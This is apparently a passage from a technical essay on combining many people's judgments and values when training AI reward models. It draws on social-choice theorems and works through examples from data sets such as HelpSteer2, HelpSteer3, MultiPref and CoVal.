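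However, adding up probabilities can waste information. Mongin and Pivato give an example in which three states have probabilities of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49. Option F yields 1 in the two likely states, and option G yields 1 in the unlikely one. Alice privately learns that the third state is false, and Bob privately learns that the first is false. Each then gives the middle state a probability of about 0.04, so both prefer F. They agree on every probability that matters to the choice, so under the restricted principle the group should choose F. But their combined information leaves only the middle state, in which G is better. Mongin and Pivato call this complementary ignorance.

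Averages of judgment scores can fail in the same way. Suppose Ann and Ben each find a different factual error in an answer and deduct two points for it, so each gives the answer 8 out of 10. The average is 8, but someone who knew about both errors would give it 6. So the value-first order is right to pool judgments before applying people's weights, but a plain average may be the wrong way to pool them.

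Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, raises another objection, about learning. In his version of the duel, gentleman 2 doesn't mind dying, so his utilities are 0 for losing and 1 for winning. He would win either because he is stronger or because he has a better weapon. Both men want to fight, before and after everyone learns that he has no better weapon. Here is the group's expected utility for the duel if both men count equally:

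| How the group forms its probabilities | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| Average the men's current probabilities each time | −0.75 | −0.19 |
| Average once, then update by Bayes' rule | −0.75 | 0.08 |
| Take geometric means, using either procedure | −0.74 | 0.01 |

With plain averages, the group's decision depends on whether it pools before or after the news. With geometric means, it multiplies the men's probabilities for each state, takes the square root and rescales the results to sum to one. Ruling out a state doesn't change the ratios between the other states' probabilities, so pooling before or after the news gives the same result.

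Assuming at least three states and fixed utilities, Dietrich shows that a group must add up utilities and take a weighted geometric mean of probabilities if it meets three conditions. The group must update by Bayes' rule on information that everyone receives, depend continuously on its members' preferences, and respect unanimous indifference when everyone has the same beliefs about everything. This last condition is weaker than Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's because people can share a belief for opposite reasons. For example, some people may think Brexit harms the economy because trustworthy advisers said so, while others think so because unreliable advisers denied it.

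Geometric means also solve Mongin and Pivato's example. Alice gives the third state a probability of zero and Bob gives zero to the first, so only the middle state keeps a positive probability. But geometric means don't always combine evidence correctly. If two people start with a probability of 0.5 and independent pieces of evidence move each of them to 0.8, their geometric mean is still 0.8, but someone with both pieces of evidence would reach 0.94. Geometric means also let anyone with positive weight rule out a state by giving it a probability of zero. In the number systems of Pivato and Tchouante (2024), a probability can instead be infinitely small without being zero.

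### Respecting some disagreements about facts

The restricted principle may ignore too many agreements. Suppose Ann faces a 100-dollar loss if it rains and would pay up to one and a half times her expected loss for insurance. The premium is 30 dollars. Ann thinks the chance of rain is 35%, and an insurer who only wants to make money on average thinks it is 20%. Both want the deal, but they disagree about the odds, so the restricted principle doesn't apply. They would both still want the deal if they agreed on 25%, since Ann would then pay up to 37.50 dollars and the insurer would expect to pay out 25.

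Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler therefore propose no-betting Pareto. It respects a unanimous preference for an option if everyone would still prefer that option under some shared set of beliefs. The insurance passes this test. The duel fails because no shared belief can give both men more than a 5/6 chance of winning.

The case of Ann and Ben shows that an option can pass the test too easily. If both believed that A deserved 10 on each value, both would prefer it to B, so A would pass a no-betting test applied to judgment scores. But neither believes this, since Ann thinks A is reckless and Ben thinks it is useless. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), whose work Mongin and Pivato review, consider only averages of people's actual beliefs. If Ann's judgments get a share t in the average and Ben's get the rest, Ann prefers A only if t is above 0.625, and Ben only if t is below 0.375, so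 no average of their judgments makes both of them prefer A.

Mongin and Pivato also describe a principle by Alon and Gayer (2016), which requires the group to follow an agreement only if each person thinks the option is better for everyone, given everyone's own utilities. By Ann's judgments, A is worth 9 to her but only 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 to Ben, who would get 6 from B. So she must think Ben is making a mistake, and the principle doesn't require the group to choose A. It is easy to ask annotators whether they think an option is better for everyone, and this needs no pooled scores. But Mongin and Pivato show that complementary ignorance defeats this principle too, along with no-betting Pareto.

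### Keeping the full Pareto principle

A group could instead respect every agreement and accept the consequences for its own rationality. Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse defend this position by arguing that no outcome is ever final. Winning a duel, for example, is still a gamble on infection, arrest and revenge. A group that respects people's preferences about outcomes but corrects their beliefs about states therefore draws an arbitrary line. Mongin calls this criticism powerful. Mongin and Pivato also take it seriously, but they add that even its defenders concede that spurious unanimity is a problem.

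The group can then add up people's expected utilities, with each person using their own probabilities. In the duel, this makes the group's utility depend on the state in a strange way, because each man's utility is weighted by how likely he thought that state was. If gentleman 1 wins, the group's total for that state is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4, so a point of utility for the confident winner counts nine times as much as a point for the man he killed. Critch and Russell's jointly built AI applies the same kind of weighting over time, gradually giving more weight to whoever predicts better.

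Mongin shows that this solution is always available if the group's utilities can depend on the state, and that it is essentially the only one. But the group then no longer has identifiable beliefs. If we double a state's probability, halve every utility in it, and rescale the probabilities to sum to one, all the group's choices stay the same. We could try to recover the probabilities by asking what each person, and the group, would choose if they held specified other beliefs. But if the Pareto principle also covers those hypothetical choices, the result is dictatorship again. On any set of states where people's utilities are independent, the group must copy one person's relative probabilities.

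Switching to a weaker theory of rationality doesn't help much. Dietrich cites a result by Chambers and Hayashi (2006) that the full Pareto principle conflicts with a complete and transitive group ranking that satisfies even one of two further axioms from Savage. One of these axioms requires the group to rank outcomes the same way whichever event occurs.

### Two sources of uncertainty

Mongin and Pivato keep the group rational and apply the Pareto principle to only part of the uncertainty. They divide each state into a subjective component, about which people may disagree, and an objective one, such as the result of a fair lottery. Suppose people disagree about whether a new drug works, but everyone accepts that a lottery will decide who gets it. The group must respect any unanimous preference between lotteries once we fix whether the drug works, but it need not respect an agreement that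 depends on opposite views of the drug.

Under suitable rationality conditions, everyone then assigns the same probabilities to the objective component but may differ on the subjective one. The group adds up people's utilities, as Harsanyi wanted, and has its own probabilities for the subjective component, which the theorem does not tie to its members' probabilities. Mongin and Pivato regard this as an advantage, because the group can infer what people know instead of averaging their conclusions. In the example with Alice and Bob, it can work out that only the middle state remains possible.

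The drawback of this freedom is that the theorem allows the group to give the drug a 10% chance of working even if everyone in it says 70%. The group therefore needs a separate theory of evidence, and someone has to decide which questions are subjective.

For Ann and Ben, this approach suggests a mixed order. A developer would first estimate the shared facts about answer A from both people's judgments and any other evidence, such as a fact-check. The developer would then apply each person's weights to those estimates and to that person's own stakes, and finally add the results across people.

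## How reward models combine people and values

The best approach for Ann and Ben was a mixed one that pooled their judgments of the facts, then applied each person's own weights and stakes. Most training methods use a simpler order, which usually follows from what the developer asks annotators to do. If annotators score accuracy and clarity separately, the developer will probably pool each score across people. If annotators only pick the better answer, each has already combined the values privately.

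| Method | First step | Second step | Who weighs the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings on separate attributes | Average the raters' scores on each attribute | Weighted sum of attributes | The developer |
| Rubric with common weights | Score the answer on each criterion | Weighted sum of criteria | Whoever sets the weights |
| Principles chosen by public vote | Count the votes on each principle | Apply the winning principles together | The AI that applies them, and its developer |
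| Overall comparisons | Each rater picks the better answer | Pool the choices | Each rater |
| A reward model for each person or group | Learn each one's reward | Take the mean, the minimum or something in between | Each person or group |
| Personalized model | Learn each person's reward | None | Each person |
| Steerable model | Pool the scores on each attribute | Let the user choose the settings | The user |

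The first three methods are value-first and the next two are person-first. The last two don't reduce everyone's preferences to one target.

### Scores on separate values

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, describe a data set from the chipmaker Nvidia. About 1,000 annotators in the United States rated answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, with at least three people rating each answer. A reward model then learned to predict one number per attribute by minimizing squared error. When people disagree, the prediction with the smallest squared error is their average, so this step pools each attribute across raters. For a single reward, the researchers used

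0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

Suppose three people rate an answer 4, 3 and 2 for helpfulness and 4, 4 and 3 for correctness, and all rate it 4 for coherence. The averages are 3, 3.67 and 4, so the formula gives a reward of 6.68. Applying the formula to each person's ratings first gives 7.6, 6.95 and 5.5, which also average 6.68. The order makes no difference here because the formula uses the same weights for everyone and leaves out the raters' own weights.

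Wang, Dong and colleagues chose the common weights that best separated preferred from rejected answers in RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts with one answer of each kind. The people who rated the answers therefore had no direct say in how much correctness should count relative to coherence. That may not matter much in this data set, because the ratings for helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94, so someone who cared only about one would rank most answers much as someone who cared only about the other would.

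The researchers also removed much of the disagreement among raters. If three raters differed by more than two points on helpfulness, two more people rated the answer, and the researchers kept the three ratings that agreed best. They then dropped about 10% of the samples because the raters still disagreed too much. These steps and other checks, such as removing annotators who often disagreed with everyone else, excluded about half of all annotations. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

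This cleaning makes sense if disagreement is mostly error, but Wang, Dong and colleagues acknowledge that some of it reflects individual preferences. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 12,000 pairs of answers from HelpSteer2 and found that annotators disagreed about which was better in 24% of them, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. Removing such disagreement also removes most of the covariance between weights and scores that would make the order matter.

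Rubrics with common weights work the same way, but the rule for combining the criteria can change the result even when everyone agrees on the weights. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) compared five such rules with equally weighted criteria. On one data set, the rules' accuracy at recovering the exact ranking of answers ranged from 31% to 77% with the language model Mistral-7B, and from 63% to 85% with the stronger Qwen3.6-27B.

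The rule also determines whether disagreement about individual criteria matters. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), human graders scored students' answers to economics tasks. They agreed very little on some criteria, such as the conclusion criterion in one task, but their total scores were stable. If one grader awards a point for the argument and none for the conclusion, and another does the reverse, both totals are 1, so the disagreement doesn't affect a sum. The disagreement would matter if an answer were only as good as its weakest criterion, as in the earlier comparison of P and Q.

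Developers increasingly use several AI judges instead of human raters, and the value-first order is used there too. In *AGORA* (2026), every judge rates every item on every dimension, such as coherence and relevance, and the method pools the ratings into one score per item and dimension, accounting for differences in the judges' reliability. Adjusting for reliability suits judgment scores, where the judges are estimating the same thing, but it would be a mistake to discount someone's personal stake because it differs from everyone else's.

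### Principles from the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to vote on principles for a chatbot. Their joint project, Collective Constitutional AI, turned the votes into a constitution, a written list of principles that an AI uses to judge answers during training. This method is value-first because people vote on each principle separately.

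A vote on a principle shows how many people support it, not how much it should count when it conflicts with another. Ann and Ben could both vote for "be helpful" and "avoid risk" but weigh them in opposite ways. Halpern and colleagues observe that resolving conflicts between the principles still requires discretion. During training, much of that discretion passes to the AI that applies the constitution, so how people weigh the principles could have no effect on the result, even if every principle had unanimous support.

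OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) started from overall judgments instead. About 1,000 people ranked four possible answers to each of up to 20 prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. The two agreed about 80% of the time. Where they didn't, OpenAI worked backward from the rankings to rules, using two methods:

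- A reasoning model proposed changes to the Model Spec and kept those that improved its agreement with the participants.
- A researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a reasoning model checked whether participants' explanations supported them.

OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some of the proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. The process began person-first, with rankings that reflected each participant's own weights, but the general rules it produced may not preserve those weights. OpenAI notes that it didn't check the final proposals with the participants, and that they judged each case in isolation, without considering how one principle might affect another.

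### One overall judgment from each person

Nvidia's later data set used the person-first order. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions to compare pairs of answers. Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from −3 (first answer much better) to 3 (second much better), with no option for a tie. Each annotator decided how to balance correctness, clarity and everything else, although the guidelines restricted this slightly. For example, people comparing answers in languages other than English had to penalize an answer in the wrong language.

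To combine the annotators' scores, the researchers averaged the three that were closest together and rounded the result to a whole number. They left pairs that rounded to zero out of the reward model's training. They also discarded pairs where even the three closest scores were more than two points apart. The final data set has 40,476 pairs and very high agreement, 0.89 on the same scale as before.

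Keeping only the three scores that agree most can reverse a result. Suppose two people find the first answer much better and three find the second slightly better, so the scores are −3, −3, 1, 1 and 1. The three 1s agree perfectly, so the pair gets a 1 and the second answer wins. The average of all five scores is −0.6, which favors the first. If the −3s are careless mistakes, the filter is right to remove them. But if they come from two specialists who noticed an error in the second answer that the others missed, the filter removes the most useful information. The short justifications that annotators had to write could help distinguish these cases.

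Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, keep people separate for longer. Their method first learns a set of features that describe answers, using everyone's comparisons. It then estimates how much each person cares about each feature, which gives each person their own reward function. Finally, it combines the N people's rewards r₁ to r_N for an answer using the formula

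(1/α) log[(e^(αr₁) + … + e^(αr_N)) / N]

As α approaches zero, this becomes the plain average. Negative values of α give more influence to the people with the lowest rewards, and in the limit only the minimum counts. Suppose one answer is worth 4 to Ann and 0 to Ben, and another is worth 1 to each:

| Rule | Rewards of 4 and 0 | Rewards of 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2 | 1 |
| α = −1 | 0.67 | 1 |
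| Minimum | 0 | 1 |

Max-min RLHF, a method by Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues, combines people's rewards by taking the minimum. All these rules give a group a way to protect its worst-off member while respecting each person's balance of values. However, the features don't need to match recognizable values like honesty or caution, so a person's reward function may not explain why they prefer an answer.

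People could also exaggerate their preferences to sway the result. To prevent this when annotators report how strongly they favor each answer, Park and colleagues design charges that make honest reporting each annotator's best strategy.

### Rewarding answers that are good on every value

If a developer adds up rewards for several values, a very high reward on one can make up for a low reward on another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, propose a transformation that limits this. They train a separate reward model for each value with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers answer y to answer z is

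σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

They define an answer as good on a value if a person would prefer it to a reference answer. For harmlessness, the reference was a refusal such as "I can't answer that." For helpfulness, they sampled 64 answers to each prompt and used the reward at the 85th percentile. An answer's chance of being good is then σ(r − r_ref), and its transformed reward is the logarithm of that chance:

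u = log σ(r − r_ref)

The logarithm comes from the training objective, which is usually to maximize the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. With a penalty strength of 1, the optimal AI gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times eᵘ, where u is the answer's reward. If u is the logarithm of the chance that the answer is good, eᵘ is that chance. By Bayes' rule, the trained AI then samples from the original model's distribution conditional on the answer being good.

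With several values, the researchers want answers that are good on all of them at once. They assume that, for a given answer, judgments on different values are independent. The chance of being good on every value is then the product of the separate chances, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

u = Σⱼ log σ(rⱼ − rⱼ_ref)

In one of their examples, an answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two values. A second answer has a 45% chance on one value and a 99% chance on the other. Relative to the references, the raw rewards add up to 4.4 for both answers, so a plain sum scores them equally. But the chance of beating the reference on both values is 0.81 for the first answer and 0.45 for the second, so the transformed reward favors the first by a factor of 1.8.

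The transformation also reduces the incentive to polish answers that are already good. If an answer's chance of beating the reference rises from 99% to 99.9%, training with raw rewards makes it about ten times as likely, while training with transformed rewards makes it only about 1% more likely. In experiments with a small PaLM 2 model and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the transformed sum improved both values together more than the plain sum did at every penalty strength tested.

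Wang, Nagpal and colleagues train each reward model on comparisons from many annotators, so people are combined before values. To see what this can hide, suppose we know Ann's and Ben's rewards for two new answers, measured from the reference:

| | Divisive: helpfulness | Divisive: caution | Steady: helpfulness | Steady: caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4.5 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | −4 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |

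For simplicity, let the pooled reward on each value be the average of Ann's and Ben's, although a model trained on their comparisons wouldn't learn exactly this average. "Divisive" then has a reward of 0.25 on each value, which the transformation turns into −0.58, for a total of −1.15. "Steady" gets −0.69 on each value, for a total of −1.39, so "Divisive" scores higher.

In the person-first order, we transform Ann's rewards first. Her 4.5 becomes −0.01 and her −4 becomes −4.02, so her total for "Divisive" is −4.03. Ben's total is the same, so their average is also −4.03. "Steady" still gets −1.39, which is now much the higher score.

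| Order | Divisive | Steady | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-first | −1.15 | −1.39 | Divisive |
| Person-first | −4.03 | −1.39 | Steady |

The reversal happens because averaging across people makes "Divisive" seem to have a 56% chance of being good on each value and a 32% chance of being good on both, compared with 25% for "Steady". But Ann and Ben each have less than a 2% chance of finding "Divisive" good on both values. If the two answers start out equally likely and the penalty strength is 1, training on the value-first reward makes "Divisive" 1.26 times as likely as "Steady", while training on the person-first reward makes it about one-fourteenth as likely.

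The same pattern holds for other numbers because the curve of log σ bends downward everywhere, so transforming an average never gives less than averaging the transformed rewards. The value-first order therefore never scores an answer lower than the person-first order does, and it scores an answer higher whenever people disagree about it. This gives divisive answers an undeserved advantage, which is the opposite of what a developer would want from a method designed to avoid serious weaknesses.

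A developer can prevent the reversal by transforming each person's reward on each value before pooling. The result is a sum over the cells of the score table, so "Divisive" gets −4.03 in either order. But this requires a reward model for each person and value, or at least for each group and value, and few data sets are large enough for that.

If the rewards are judgment scores, averaging first has a better justification. Ann and Ben can't both be right about "Divisive", and if each makes separate mistakes on each value, 0.25 is a reasonable estimate. It is less reasonable if one of them understands the answer better. The answer is then very poor on one of the two values, whether Ann or Ben is right, and the average hides this. The assumption that judgments on different values are independent also fails, because learning who is right about helpfulness tells us who is right about caution.

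### Several values and several groups

Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, combine values and groups in one method. Every group uses the same reward rⱼ for value j, but group n has its own weights αⱼ and its own exponent p, which can't be greater than 1:

group n's reward = (Σⱼ αⱼrⱼᵖ)^(1/p)

This is a weighted power mean, so a lower p makes a group's score depend more on its lowest-scoring values. Xiong and Singh describe the common rewards as inherent and the weights as subjective. That description fits judgments about shared facts once people have settled their disagreements, but not personal stakes, because an answer that helps one group may be useless to another.

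Each group also sets a minimum level for its overall reward, which defines a region of acceptable results. Suppose Ann and Ben each represent a group, use their usual weights with p = 1, and require a reward of at least 5. Average rewards of 6 for helpfulness and 0 for caution satisfy Ann's group, which gets 5.4, but Ben's gets only 0.6. Rewards of 5 and 5 satisfy both. The method can pursue either of two goals:

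- **Consensus:** get as close as possible to the region that every group accepts.
- **Least total shortfall:** measure how far the result is from each group's own region, then minimize a weighted combination of these distances.

Both goals are person-first, with groups in place of people. At each training step, the algorithm finds the shortest path from the current average rewards to the target region and uses the path's direction as temporary weights on the values. If caution is furthest behind, for example, it gets the most weight. The AI then trains on an ordinary weighted sum, and the algorithm recalculates the weights at the next step.

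A shortcut for weighted sums avoids retraining. A developer trains one model for each value, raises each model's probability for an answer to the power of that value's weight, and multiplies the results. Suppose a model trained for helpfulness gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while a model trained for caution gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With equal weights, the combined probabilities are 0.38 and 0.62 after rescaling to sum to 1.

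Xiong and Singh also suggest a way to learn a group's weights. For each pair of answers, the group reports which value shows the most important difference and which answer is better on that value. If a group keeps naming caution even when the answers differ more in helpfulness, it must give caution a high weight.

They tested the consensus method on a Llama 2 model with two groups, one that combined values using p = 0.5 and one that counted only its lowest-scoring value. They paired harmlessness with either humor or helpfulness and tried five sets of weights for each pair. In seven of the ten cases, the method came closer to the target region than a variant of max-min RLHF did. Because these distances come from automated reward models, they show that the method optimizes its target fairly well but don't show that real groups would be satisfied.

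The method also averages each value's reward over all the AI's answers before it combines the values, and this order matters too. Suppose an AI gives half its users a helpful but reckless answer, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the other half a careful but useless one, with rewards of 0 and 1. Both averages are 0.5, so even a group that looks only at the weakest value gives the AI 0.5, although the weakest value in every answer is 0. The same problem arose with the two grants that were useless without each other, and the solution is again to combine the values first, here within each answer, as the log-sigmoid method does.

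### Models that don't settle on one target

If Ann and Ben can each have their own AI, nobody has to combine their preferences. Park and colleagues also use their personal reward functions to train a separate model for each person. Everyone's data helps to learn the features, so a new user only needs to supply enough comparisons to estimate their own weights.

Training a reward model for every user may be too expensive, so Park and colleagues also sort people into clusters and train one model for each. Each person joins the cluster whose reward model best predicts their choices. With more clusters, people share a model with others who are more like them, but each model has less training data. Each model still has to combine the preferences of everyone in its cluster, so the order of aggregating across people and values can matter within a cluster.

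Steerable models let users adjust an AI without training a new one. SteerLM, which Wang, Dong and colleagues extend, learns to write answers with requested attribute levels. By default, they requested the top score of 4 on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, but only 2 on complexity and verbosity. *Swiss-Knife* (2026) classifies such methods by where they store the description of the AI's objective. Ordinary training stores a single objective in the network. SteerLM stores multiple objectives there and the prompt selects among them, so users can't go beyond the combinations fixed in training. Other methods freeze the network and keep the description separate, so someone can change it without retraining.

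Steerable models often combine a value-first step with personal weights. They learn what counts as helpful or cautious from everyone's pooled ratings, then let each user set how much each value matters. This is close to the mixed order that suited shared facts, but it can fail when the stakes are personal. In the original example, the pooled scores for answer A were 5 and 5. If Ann sets her weights to 0.9 and 0.1, the system scores A at 5 for her and chooses B, which gets 6, even though Ann's own score for A is 9. Her weights don't prevent this error because the system applies them to other people's experience of A instead of hers.

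Much of the research on pluralism in AI also works with groups instead of individuals. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) covers 29 papers that compare AI systems with data about real populations. Some of these papers have more than one target, and of the 38 targets in total, 17 are countries, 14 are smaller groups and 7 are whole populations. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) builds a large preference data set from the nationally representative Integrated Values Survey. A model that represents a country well can still misrepresent most of its people if it combines their values badly.

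Personalization has other limits. OpenAI says that no single set of behaviors is likely to suit everyone, but that defaults remain powerful. It suggests that there could one day be several defaults based on different value systems, but someone would still have to choose them and set the limits on what users can change. And if Ann's preferred answer puts Ben at risk, giving each of them a personal AI doesn't resolve their conflict.

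### How often does the order matter?

The examples show that the order can reverse a ranking, but not how often it does so with real annotators. Measuring that would require a complete score table for many answers, along with each person's weights. Current data sets provide only parts of this. One of the most useful is MultiPref, which *ResponseRank* (2025) describes. It contains 10,461 pairs of answers. Two experts and two crowdworkers compared the answers in each pair on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, as well as overall.

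| Data set | People per item | Judgments on separate values | Overall judgment | Personal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1, since people had their own conversations | yes, for the favorite response | yes | yes |
| CoVal | about 17 | no, people rated the criteria themselves | yes | yes, for each criterion |
| HelpSteer2 | 3 to 5 | yes | only through helpfulness | no |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 3 to 5 | no | yes | no |
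| MultiPref | 4 | yes | yes | no, but we can estimate them |

There seems to be no published study that calculates both orders from the same people's ratings of the same answers, though one could easily be missed in such a large literature. CoVal's validation study comes closest. Hitzig and colleagues asked 982 people to rank three answers to each of up to 20 of 140 prompts. One answer was the top-ranked one from the original study, and the other two were new rewrites of it. They then compared a value-first ranking, which used the crowd's average rating of each criterion, with a person-first ranking, which averaged the positions that people gave each answer. The two rankings agreed on 75% of pairs, or 76% with a shorter list of criteria, where chance would give 50%.

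The order of aggregation can't explain all of the remaining 25%. Some of what people cared about may be missing from the criteria, and the system may have misjudged which answers met them. Some of the people were also different, since 297 of the 982 hadn't taken part in the original study. The 25% does show that scoring answers by pooled criteria is far from equivalent to averaging people's rankings, but it isn't an estimate of how often the order matters.

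MultiPref would allow a cleaner test:

1. Turn each judgment into a number that is positive if the rater prefers the first answer and negative if they prefer the second.
2. For each rater, find the weights on the three values that best predict their overall judgments. The data set has 227 raters and nearly 42,000 sets of judgments, or about 184 per rater, which should be enough to estimate three weights for most of them.
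3. For the person-first result, apply each rater's weights to their own scores and average the totals. For the value-first result, average the scores on each value and apply the raters' average weights.
4. Count how often the two results favor different answers.

Here is an invented pair of answers for which they do. The weights are in the order helpfulness, truthfulness, harmlessness:

| | Weights | Helpfulness | Truthfulness | Harmlessness | Total |
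|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Rater 2 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Rater 3 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Rater 4 | one third each | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Average | one third each | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.35 |

The first answer wins with a person-first result of 0.35, but the second wins when the value-first result is used, which is −0.25. Majority votes produce the same reversal, because three of the four raters prefer the first answer overall, but three of the four prefer the second on each value.

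The third step uses estimated totals instead of people's stated overall judgments to keep the test fair. If raters also cared about style, for example, their stated judgments would differ from the value-first result for reasons unrelated to the order of aggregation. A researcher could measure the effect of such other concerns separately by checking how well the estimated totals predict the stated judgments.

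Some reversals would occur by chance, since four people are a small sample and their estimated weights contain errors. A researcher could estimate how many by shuffling the weights among the raters of each pair and repeating the count. The real gap between the orders also tends to be larger in a whole population than in a small group. If four raters are a random sample, their covariance will average three quarters of the population's.

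Other features of the data could hide the effect. A rater who likes an answer may mark it as better on every value, which makes their weights irrelevant. The answers may also be too similar to reveal disagreement. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences vary substantially more than language models' responses do. If none of the answers takes a clear side on a question that divides people, comparing them won't show the division.

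Rating scales can also cause problems. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that evaluators who scored ideas on several dimensions often had close to zero agreement on exact scores, though they agreed more on which ideas were above average. If one rater uses the whole scale and another uses only the middle, a plain average gives the first rater more influence, whether it is taken across people or across values first.

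The hardest part is telling differences in values from mistakes. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied posts that three annotators had labeled as hateful, offensive or neither. When two disagreed with the third, there was no way to know whether the third had a different standard or had misread the post. The paper suggests testing larger groups of annotators with known backgrounds, possibly using DICES, a data set of safety ratings. More raters would show whether disagreements follow people's backgrounds. A developer could also ask the same people to judge some pairs again a few weeks later. Careless mistakes would mostly disappear the second time, while differences in values should persist.

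## What comparison data can and cannot tell a reward model

Adding up people's rewards makes sense only if a point of Ann's reward counts for as much as a point of Ben's. Comparing people's rewards this way was already a problem for Harsanyi's sum, and the usual training data make it worse, because annotators often pick the better of two answers without saying how much better it is.

### Gaps without levels

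In the Bradley-Terry model, a person's choice between two answers depends only on the gap between the answers' rewards. If we add 5 to all of Ben's rewards, the model predicts the same choices. Comparisons can therefore show how far apart Ben's rewards are, but not how high they are.

The model measures the gap between two options by how consistently a person chooses one over the other. If Ann picks A over B 95% of the time and Ben does so 73% of the time, her gap is about 3 and his is about 1. She may care three times as much, or she may read more carefully. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) finds that comparison probabilities alone can't separate reward from attention or from a bias toward some default. If annotators pay more attention to some questions than to others, the fitted model can reverse their true ranking. Even someone who picks A every time might prefer it slightly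 or enormously.

### Why the group has to add

The missing levels don't affect a sum, because raising all of Ben's rewards by 5 raises every answer's total equally. They do affect other rules, as the two answers from the earlier comparison of averages and minimums show:

| Rewards (Ann, Ben) | First answer | Second answer | Average favors | Minimum favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | first | second |
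| Ben's rewards raised by 5 | 4, 5 | 1, 6 | first | first |

Both rows predict the same choices, so a developer who uses the minimum is relying on numbers that the data can't supply.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, generalize this point in their Proposition 3.1. Let f be a rule that turns people's rewards for an answer into a group reward. Suppose f ranks the answers the same way for every set of rewards that fits the comparisons. Then, under weak conditions such as continuity, f must be affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. The proof has three steps:

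1. Let r list everyone's rewards for an answer, and let c list one constant per person. Comparisons can't distinguish r from r + c, so f(r + c) must rank the answers the same way for every c.
2. Shirali and colleagues infer that f(r₂ + c) − f(r₁ + c) depends only on r₂ − r₁. Call this difference ψ(r₂ − r₁).
3. Moving from one answer's rewards to another's in two stages gives ψ(r + Δ) = ψ(r) + ψ(Δ). Only linear functions satisfy this equation under the weak conditions, and f(r) = f(0) + ψ(r), so f is affine.

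The second step doesn't follow from equal rankings alone. Cubing the sum of Ann's and Ben's rewards ranks the answers the same way whatever the constants are, but the rule isn't affine. For a continuous rule, equal rankings show only that the group ranks answers by some weighted sum of the individual rewards. This matters little for training, though, because the usual penalty for moving away from the original model makes the AI's final behavior depend on the differences between group rewards as well as their order. If the constants mustn't change that behavior, the second step holds.

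The proposition excludes the minimum and the product of people's rewards, but it does not determine the weights. Shirali and colleagues treat equal weights as the natural default and describe the choice of weights as a social and policy question.

It also assumes that f depends only on the rewards for the answer in question. A developer can avoid it by subtracting each person's reward for a reference answer, as the log-sigmoid transformation does. The constants then cancel, and even the minimum gives a definite result. But if the reference is a refusal, this treats a refusal as equally good for everyone, when a refusal may leave someone asking about chest pain much worse off than someone asking for a joke.

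### What this means for the order

When annotators compare answers overall, each person's reward already combines the values by that person's own rule. Without a reference answer, the group has to add these rewards. Maksa's solution implies that a developer can compute this sum value-first only if each person's reward is a sum with one term per value. If people use a curved rule in which values interact, the order matters, as it did when people multiplied relevance by clarity. Taking the logarithm of each person's product would turn it into a sum. However, the comparisons determine the gaps between that person's rewards, and the logarithm would change those gaps.

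If annotators instead compare answers on each value separately, every cell of the score table has its own unknown constant. Suppose one answer has fitted rewards of 3 for relevance and 1 for clarity, and another has 2 and 2. The products are 3 and 4, so the second answer scores higher. Adding 5 to both clarity rewards fits the comparisons equally well, but it changes the products to 18 and 14, so the first answer scores higher. Without a reference answer, a developer with only these data can use only weighted sums, both across values and across people. The order of aggregation then makes no difference if every cell keeps its own weight, but a weighted sum leaves out any interactions between values that people care about. Overall comparisons preserve those interactions, which is a reason to collect them and combine each person's values first.

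### One reward model for everyone

Developers usually pool everyone's comparisons and fit a single reward model. With unlimited data and a separate reward for every answer, the fitted model ranks answers by their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Halpern and colleagues trace this result back to an equation that Ernst Zermelo published in 1929, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell brought it to reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2023.

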